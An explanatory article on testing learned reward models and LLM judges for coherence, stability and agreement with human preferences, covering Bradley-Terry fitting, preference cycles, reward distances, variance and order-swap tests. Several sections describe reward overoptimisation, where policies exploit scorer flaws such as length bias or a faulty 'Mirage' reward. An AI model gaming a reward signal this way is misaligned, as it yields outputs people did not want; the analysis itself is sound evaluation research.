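# How to tell whether a learned reward model is coherent, stable and aligned with human judgement

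## What a reward model is and what it would mean to rely on one

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Of two responses to the same prompt, the one people would prefer should get the higher score. Developers of language models use these scores when asking a person to judge each response would be too slow or expensive. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

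Automatic scoring is older than RLHF. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recounts how researchers trained text generators on word-overlap scores, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, and got clumsy text that scored well. Scorers fitted to human judgements offered a way to avoid this problem, but researchers were slower to test these scorers than to use them. Gehrmann points out that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, contains no evaluation of its reward model. According to Lambert, a research literature on reward models formed only in 2024, much of it around benchmarks, the first of which was RewardBench.

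### Fitting scores to comparisons

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Annotators usually see the responses side by side and record their choice on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that does not allow ties. Developers normally keep only which response was preferred and discard how strongly. Meta's Llama 2 team used preference strength as a margin in training, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. Annotators can also rank more than two responses. For InstructGPT they ranked four to nine, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

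The label can also come from another language model, upvotes on a question-and-answer site, or a check against a known answer in mathematics. Whatever its source, the label only ranks the "chosen" response above the other one, and both may be wrong.

To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

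$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward model. Equal scores give a 50% prediction. A score difference of 1.1 means a 75% predicted preference for the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2.2 means 90%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the following loss, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

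$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.29 if the chosen response scores 1.1 higher than the rejected one and 1.39 if it scores 1.1 lower, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the model's training.

A reward model is usually itself a language model with a small linear layer added. It processes the prompt and response together, and the added layer converts the final internal vector into a single number. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls that vector, after training, the "preference representation" and treats it as the location of the learned preferences.

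The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the training gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), a higher score means only that, for a given prompt, the raters who produced the data are more likely to prefer that response. The formula assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that people who prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate this assumption.

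### Scalar, multi-score, generative and implicit reward models

Reward models differ in how they arrive at a judgement, and some checks make sense for only one kind. The grouping below adapts the one in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

- A scalar reward model returns one number per response. This is the standard kind described above. Since it scores each response separately, its rankings for a prompt cannot run in a circle.
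- A multi-score reward model returns several numbers, for instance one for helpfulness and one for safety. Developers combine them with fixed weights, or with a further learned component that chooses the weights to suit the prompt.
- A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgement, often with reasons, before giving a verdict or score. Researchers also call it an LLM judge. It often takes in both responses at once, which leaves room for contradictions that a scalar model rules out by its design. Lambert finds that generative models tend to trail other reward models on benchmarks.
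- An implicit reward model has no separate scorer. In direct preference optimisation, developers train the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The reward for a response is then a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the trained model over its probability under the model before this training. Zhong and colleagues report that such methods generally do worse at reward modelling than explicit scorers.

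Developers of mathematical and coding systems also use outcome and process reward models, which predict whether a final answer or a reasoning step is correct. These predictions can be checked against facts, whereas a helpfulness score can be checked only against people's judgements.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler of the two main uses. A developer draws *n* responses from the policy (the language model whose responses the reward model scores) and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Only the ranking matters, so any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order gives the same result.

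Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, of which they keep a frozen copy. The quantity to maximise is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

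where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen copy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. It takes responses from the current policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they have become.

The same measure applies to best-of-n sampling, where it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Keeping the best of 16 responses gives a divergence of about 1.8. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went as far as the best of 60,000, a divergence of about 10. Divergences are not easily comparable between methods, though. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI work that applied RLHF to summaries, human labellers found best-of-n and PPO similar in quality at equal average reward, although PPO had diverged more from the starting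 policy.

Both methods push towards responses unlike the training data, and part of the reason is plain statistics. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error. Picking the highest score then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Gao and colleagues work this out for normally distributed quality and error: the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

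$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. Under these assumptions, responses with higher scores are still better on average.

The problem is worse when the relation between score and quality changes at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to favour length. Selecting for high scores then favours answers longer than any in the training data, at lengths where more words no longer help. Best-of-n sampling finds such answers by picking rare responses that the starting policy could already produce. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and then samples from the changed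 policy, so the shift accumulates. The KL penalty limits this shift but does not correct the reward model's errors.

In overoptimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops rising or falls. Experiments have tracked how this develops under different amounts of optimisation. Lambert emphasises collecting preference data from the model being trained, partly because new pairs from the current policy help reduce the problem. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, he describes the underlying difficulty as an objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately, but they want it to produce a good policy.

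### Coherence, stability and alignment

Relying on a reward model therefore means relying on scores for responses that nobody has labelled, including some of a kind that no annotator has seen. The phrase "reward manifold" sometimes refers to the whole pattern of scores that a reward model assigns over possible prompts and responses, including the internal representation that produces them. That is its meaning here, but the phrase has no settled technical definition. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns inferring rewards from observed behaviour, it refers to the geometric shape of the reward in a space of features.

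Three properties of that pattern bear on whether to trust it.

A reward model is coherent if its judgements do not contradict each other. If it ranks A above B and B above C on one dimension of quality, it should not rank C above A on that dimension. Its judgements on different dimensions (helpfulness, correctness and safety) should also be consistent with one another.

A reward model is stable if its judgements change little when we vary something that should not matter, such as the random seed, the sample of training data or the wording of a response. A common measure is the flip rate, the share of preference pairs whose predicted winner changes.

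Alignment is agreement between the model's judgements and those of the people it should represent, including on responses unlike its training data. The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Alignment is always with particular people. Gehrmann observes, for instance, that judgements about when to refuse a request depend on the application and the policies of the organisation behind it, so a reward model that suits one developer may misrepresent another's judgements.

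### Why a consistent scorer can still be wrong

Coherence and stability are close to what measurement theory calls reliability, which is whether an instrument gives consistent results. Alignment corresponds to validity, which is whether the instrument measures the right thing. An instrument can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, a scorer that counts the words in a response never ranks response A above B, B above C and C above A. It has no seed or training data, so retraining can't change it, and swapping one word for another doesn't change the score. But it scores a rambling wrong answer above a short correct one. A tester could expose this by padding a response with empty phrases, but only if they thought to try it.

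A scorer that always prefers the longer response can beat chance on preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this rule on three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. It picked the preferred response in 55.7% of pairs for web question answering, 59.6% for technical questions and 63.1% for a set of synthetic dialogues. Learned reward models reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%, and their scores correlated strongly with length, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.72.

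Next the team ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a set target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting responses to the starting policy's in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may favour length. They also used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the figures can't be applied to current reward models. The results still show that a good win rate can be weak evidence of what a scorer rewards.

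Pairwise accuracy can mislead in the same way, because it depends on which pairs are in the test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines RewardBench, whose designers tried to control for length by keeping chosen responses no longer than rejected ones. This reversed the bias, so picking the shorter response is now right on 59.7% of pairs. The same word counter that beat chance on all three of Singhal's datasets would get about 40% on RewardBench. One easy remedy is to report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where it lost, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does, because a scorer that relies on length does well on one group and badly on the other.

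Chen and colleagues compare a scorer that passes every consistency test to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves quality unchanged and change it when an edit alters the quality being judged. They prove that a judge can have any combination of success rates on these two tasks, because the rates concern different edits. They then tested seven language-model judges on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence. Some edits changed only format, register or word order. Others widened a claim or removed its hedges, and three human annotators decided whether the new version claimed too much. At a matched level of consistency, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. These were generative judges working on one narrow question, and trained scalar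 models may behave differently, but the gap is too wide to treat consistency as a sign of validity.

Some reliability statistics depend on the answers being scored as well as on the scorer. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists with known correct marks. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's marks, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the correct marks. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either correct labels or a deliberate change in the wording of the instructions.

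A reward model can also be coherent without being stable. Every retrained copy of a scalar reward model ranks responses without cycles, but the copies can rank the same responses differently. A generative judge that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A after every retraining would be stable but incoherent. Alignment doesn't guarantee stability either. Two copies that each agree with people on 80% of pairs can disagree with each other on up to 40% if their errors fall on different pairs.

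Alignment and coherence can conflict. Three annotators may each rank A, B and C consistently while a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A scalar reward model can then match at most two of the three majorities. A pairwise judge could match all three, but it would then fail a test for circular rankings.

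## What theory says preference data can and cannot determine

Preference comparisons cannot determine some features of a reward model's scores, however many a developer collects. No single score can reproduce certain patterns of preference. A reward model can also agree with nearly all the labels and still lead to a bad policy or very slow training.

### The arbitrary constant for each prompt

Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, any added quantity $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone cancels:

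$$\big[r(x,y_1)+C(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+C(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The loss on any set of preference pairs therefore stays the same, even if the constant differs for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason. The value of $C(x)$ that a trained network ends up with for each prompt depends on its architecture, random seed and course of training, not on the annotators' choices.

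Suppose reward model A scores two responses to one prompt 5 and 4, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. Model B scores the first pair 0 and −1, and the second pair 3 and 2. Both models predict a 73% preference for the higher-scored response in each pair, so they have the same loss. Yet model A seems to rate the first pair more highly than the second, while model B seems to do the opposite.

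The constant does no harm in best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, it adds the same amount to the expected reward whatever the policy does, so the best policy doesn't change. Raw scores can mislead in other uses. A rule such as "discard every response that scores below 2" may filter out prompts instead of poor responses, and average scores from different reward models can't be meaningfully compared. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the constant also affects ensembles. If it puts all of one member's scores for a prompt below the other members' scores, taking the minimum across members reproduces that member's ranking.

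Developers can remove the ambiguity by adopting a convention. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to $(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Members of an ensemble then share a zero point. Scores are still not comparable across prompts, because the penalty centres each pair on zero whether both answers are terrible or both are excellent.

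Comparing rewards across prompts requires labels other than preferences between responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to limit comparisons to responses that share a prompt. If annotators also compare responses to different prompts, $C(x)$ no longer cancels, and enough of these comparisons leave only one undetermined constant for the whole dataset. Annotators can also judge single responses against a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both a mean score and a spread for each response. Preference pairs alone cannot determine even the scale of such a model, but labels for two fixed quality thresholds determine both the mean and the spread.

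### When one score can represent a group

The next limit concerns the order of the scores. Three annotators with consistent views can still produce circular majorities, for example with these rankings of responses A, B and C:

- the first prefers A to B to C
- the second prefers B to C to A
- the third prefers C to A to B

A group of three annotators prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Social choice theory calls this a Condorcet cycle. To match these majorities, a reward model would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. A model trained on these votes with the Bradley-Terry loss gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although no annotator is indifferent between any two of them.

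*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is tied, some reward function agrees with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. The impossibility above shows that a cycle rules out such a function. Without ties or cycles, the majorities rank the responses from best to worst, and each response's score can be the number of others it beats. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so a tester only needs to check triples.

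The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward function exists, but standard training may not find it. Suppose three of five annotators rank A above B above C, and the other two rank B above C above A. The majority preferences have no cycle and rank A first, B second and C third. If the data cover all pairs equally, the Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by their average share of votes won. A wins 60% of votes against both B and C, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The fitted model therefore ranks B first, even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

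Matching the exact percentages is harder still. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry formula requires 69% to prefer A to C. If the real figure is different, the model's percentages will have an error that more data cannot remove, even when it ranks the three in the right order.

Liu and colleagues randomly sampled mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle in about 6% of them. They also proved that, with at least three annotators ranking at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some responses are better than others, as long as the differences in their appeal stay within fixed bounds.

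Language models can produce an enormous number of responses to a prompt, so a perfect reward function probably doesn't exist for many open-ended questions. The practical loss may still be small, because a single cycle among thousands of responses is enough to rule out a perfect function, and that cycle may involve three answers that people find about equally good. The theorem concerns disagreement within a group, so it doesn't show whether actual models contradict themselves, which researchers test directly.

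### How a model's representation hides or exposes cycles

Liu and colleagues treat the responses as a fixed list of distinct options. But a neural reward model computes its score from an internal vector, so two responses with the same vector must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine what this does to the impossibility result. They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts:

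$$\text{avoidable loss}=\text{embedding loss}+\text{agreement cost}$$

The embedding loss is the information the model discards by treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost is the remaining mismatch between the preferences the representation can distinguish and those a single score predicts. Each is an average KL divergence between two preference probabilities.

Their example uses three responses in a cycle, where each wins its comparison by two votes to one. Two yes-or-no features describe the responses, and the model may receive one feature or both. With both, it can distinguish all three responses, so no information is lost. But no score can fit these preferences, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to $3\log 2$, whereas differences between scores around any cycle must add up to zero. With only the first feature, two of the responses look identical, so the model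 can't detect the cycle. It must give those two responses the same score and therefore predict 50% for a pair on which people are split two to one.

With either one or both features, the best available prediction is 50% for every pair, and the avoidable loss is about 0.057 per pair. That loss is entirely agreement cost when both features are used and entirely embedding loss when only one is. Removing one feature therefore eliminates the visible contradiction without improving any prediction.

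Dong and colleagues prove that, as a representation becomes finer, the lower bound on the embedding loss falls and the lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They tested this on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, using small pretrained sentence encoders. As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell, the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

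That last finding supports small representations less than it appears to. A finer representation that keeps every distinction of a coarser one can reproduce any scores the coarser one allows, so with exact fitting and no extra restriction on the scores, its best total loss can't be higher. The intermediate minimum presumably reflects how the experiments fitted or estimated the scores. A firmer lesson for measuring coherence is that a reward model may show few conflicts because it cannot distinguish between the responses on which people disagree.

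### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

If several sets of scores can express the same preferences, a comparison between reward functions has to ignore differences that don't affect those preferences. Researchers developed distance measures that do this for reinforcement learning in games and robotics, where an agent moves through a series of states and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$.

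The older way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* how this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The trained agent correctly goes to A, so the mistake shows up only if A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B. Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward.

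Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the reward functions directly. It ignores positive rescaling and "potential shaping", which assigns a number $\Phi$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. In the discounted sum along a path, these additions cancel except at the two ends, so they don't change which policy is best. EPIC compares two reward functions in three steps.

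1. Put each reward function into a standard form that removes any shaping. With random states $S$ and $S'$ and a random action $A$, the standard form is
$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$
2. Sample many transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. Correlation ignores scale.
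3. Convert the correlation into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong function. The limit is proportional to the distance and to a factor $K$, which bounds how many times more likely any transition is under an optimised policy than under the coverage distribution. If an optimised policy often makes transitions that are rare in the test samples, $K$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

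Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC leaves out another harmless difference. In a random environment, two rewards can divide the payoff differently among possible next states but give the same expected payoff for every action. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) removes this difference as well as shaping. One way to do so is to pick any policy $\pi$, calculate the value $V^\pi(s)$ it can expect from each state, and replace the reward with

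$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

The next step divides the result by its size, and the last measures the distance between the two normalised functions. A STARC distance of zero means the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, where regret is measured as a share of the range of achievable reward. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

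These distances are hard to use on language models, mainly because they need a reference reward to compare with. Wang, Ou and colleagues note in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that the true reward is unavailable in most practical settings. For language models, developers have only a sample of human comparisons. They can still measure the distance between two learned reward models. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping models by this distance, assuming that larger groups are more likely to be right, but models trained on similar data may share a mistake.

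Computing EPIC's standard form exactly is also feasible only in small environments, because it requires every transition, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025). Sampling introduces errors. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, which should have been zero. The estimate for the reward with its sign reversed was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly.

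Part of the procedure does carry over. If a reward model scores only complete responses, each prompt is a state, each response is an action, and the episode ends after one step. Potential shaping then reduces to adding $C(x)$, and converting to the standard form amounts to subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of a fixed sample of responses. A developer can do this for two reward models and correlate the results with little compute, but the correlation covers only the kinds of response in the sample.

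### High accuracy and a bad best-of-n result

Rare mistakes can matter a great deal once a reward model is used to select responses. Suppose one in every 100 responses from a policy is bad, and the reward model scores these bad responses above all the others but ranks every other pair correctly. If a tester draws two responses at random, the reward model misranks them only when exactly one is bad. This happens with probability $2\times0.01\times0.99$, or 1.98%, so pairwise accuracy is about 98%.

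Best-of-n sampling picks a bad response whenever the sample contains one:

$$P(\text{bad response wins})=1-0.99^n$$

This is 1% with one draw, 15% for the best of 16, 63% for the best of 100, and above 99% for the best of 500. The reward model and its accuracy on random pairs are the same in every case.

How low the error rate must be depends on how many responses the reward model chooses from. If a share $\varepsilon$ of responses are bad but get top scores, choosing the best of $n$ fails with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This probability is at most $n\varepsilon$, so a low enough error rate does protect a fixed $n$. To keep failures below 1% for the best of 100, these bad responses must make up no more than about one in 10,000. Pairwise accuracy would then be 99.98%, so a tester would see the problem in only one random pair out of 5,000, and ordinary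 labelling mistakes would easily hide it.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem either. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose all the good responses have equal scores. The bad ones then make up half of the output once they score $\beta\log 99$, or about $4.6\beta$, higher. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 0.46 is enough, which corresponds to a predicted preference of only 61% under the Bradley-Terry model.

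Gleave and colleagues built a reward function with this kind of fault, called Mirage. In their test, an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward function learned from preferences. The first three columns give the EPIC distance from the true reward, using samples from different policies, and the last gives the true return of a policy trained on each reward.

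| Reward used for training | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture of both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave −5.2. With samples from the random policy or the expert, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than the learned reward did, but it produced a far worse agent. Only the mixture visited the faulty spot often enough to reveal it. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that accuracy on a held-out test holds for the distribution of the test data, and that optimising the reward changes the distribution.

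### Score variance and the speed of training

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be a poor training signal. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. When all the responses the policy tends to produce have nearly the same score, the reward changes the policy very little.

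Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance. For one prompt, reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

that is, the variance of the scores over responses drawn from the policy $\pi$. Adding $C(x)$ leaves it unchanged. The theorem states that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power $-1/3$. If variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The same bound applies to true quality. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues prove that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly once training starts.

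A perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If a reward model correctly ranked a policy's four most likely responses but scored them 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504, training would barely change the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate model can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost entirely inaccurate one can improve the policy quickly if it scores a single good response much higher than everything else. They also prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can make training arbitrarily slow for another, since the two policies produce different responses. Both proofs assume exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. For best-of-n sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

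In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training prompts whose responses came from the starting policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The other responses came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also altered ArmoRM so that its scores were closer together but its rankings stayed the same. They put all scores on a common scale, which matters because doubling every score quadruples the variance.

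| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Altered ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

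Training on the altered ArmoRM raised true quality, as measured by ArmoRM, much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures rest on seven reward functions at most, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be slow. With longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, so high variance speeds up early gains and accuracy matters more later. Other experiments have found only a loose link between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy.

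A developer can raise the variance of a reward model's scores by multiplying them all by a constant, but this has the same effect as a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty. Rescaling doesn't help a reward model that separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that most improved true quality differed between language models. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but true quality did not rise to match. Developers therefore have to measure both variance and accuracy on responses from the policy they intend to train.

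## Checking whether a model's own judgements contradict one another

Testers can check a model's judgements for contradictions without human labels, because they compare the judgements only with each other. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so its preferences can't be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) or depend on which response comes first. Tests for these two contradictions are therefore informative only for models that read two responses together, as many generative reward models do.

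### Swapping the order of two responses

The simplest test is to show the judge each pair of responses twice, reversing their order the second time. Order-swap agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response both times. A judge that always picks the first response scores 0%, and one that picks at random scores about 50%.

A verdict can also change because the judge's output is partly random. The swap measure in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) captures both this randomness and position bias. To separate the two, a tester can also show the judge each pair again in the same order and count how often the verdict changes.

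Some benchmarks build the test into accuracy by counting a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders, so a judge that guesses at random scores 25%. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small generative judge, was right on 78.6% of RewardBench pairs in the ordinary test, but on only 69.7% when both orders had to be right. If its accuracy is the same in either order, it was right in exactly one order on 17.8% of pairs (twice the gap between the two scores), and position or chance decided its verdict on those pairs.

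A judge's accuracy can stay almost the same when the order of two answers is swapped, even if many of its verdicts change. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions and tested three language-model judges on a sample. Swapping the answers changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. But a judge could change its verdict on 20% of pairs with no change in accuracy if half the changes corrected a mistake and half introduced one.

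### The three-way cycle rate

The cycle rate is the share of triples of responses for which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chooses at random has a cycle rate of 25%.

If a judge has compared every pair among $n$ responses, a tester can count the cycles without going through the triples. Let $w_i$ be the number of other responses that response $i$ beats. Then

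$$\text{number of cycles}=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i\binom{w_i}{2}$$

The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two, and the sum counts those triples. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate the "coefficient of consistency", which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. The highest possible cycle rate is 100% for three responses and 50% for five, and approaches 25% as the set grows. In a large set, a cycle rate of 10% therefore gives a coefficient of only about 0.6.

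The table shows the results for Jahan's three judges, whose verdicts were the majority of three runs.

| Judge | Accuracy | Change in accuracy after swap | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | +0.5 points | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.4% | −1.7 points | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 68.3% | −2.0 points | 15.3% |

The cycle rates differ by a factor of three, while the accuracies are within about one point of each other. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence of agreement with people. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe current models.

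Cycle rates from different studies are hard to compare because studies count different things. Jahan and colleagues call a triple testable only if the first two comparisons form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B beats both A and C, the third comparison can't create a cycle. If their rates are shares of testable triples, a judge that guessed at random would have a cycle rate of 50%. With comparisons in random order, a cycle rate of 15.3% among testable triples would correspond to only about 5.7% among all triples.

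*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) instead measures the share of groups of four or five responses that contain at least one violation. GPT-4o's rate was 11.7% for groups of four and 24.3% for groups of five. The same judge gets a higher rate with larger groups because they contain more triples. There are four triples in a group of four and ten in a group of five.

Wang and colleagues also allow ties, and most of the violations they found involve them. For example, a judge may rate A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefer C to A. This doesn't have to be a contradiction, because a judge that detects only differences of 5 or more will give these verdicts if the three responses have qualities of 70, 74 and 78. Testers should report such cases separately from cycles. In the standard procedure, a verdict that changed with the order of the responses counted as a tie. When Wang and colleagues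 instead added up the judge's probabilities for each verdict over both orders and chose the most likely verdict, GPT-4o's violation rate for groups of four fell to 2.8%.

The number of cycles can also exaggerate how inconsistent a judge is. Suppose a judge ranks ten responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. That one verdict creates eight cycles among the 120 triples. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* therefore also measures the fewest verdicts a tester would have to change to get a valid ranking, which is one in this example.

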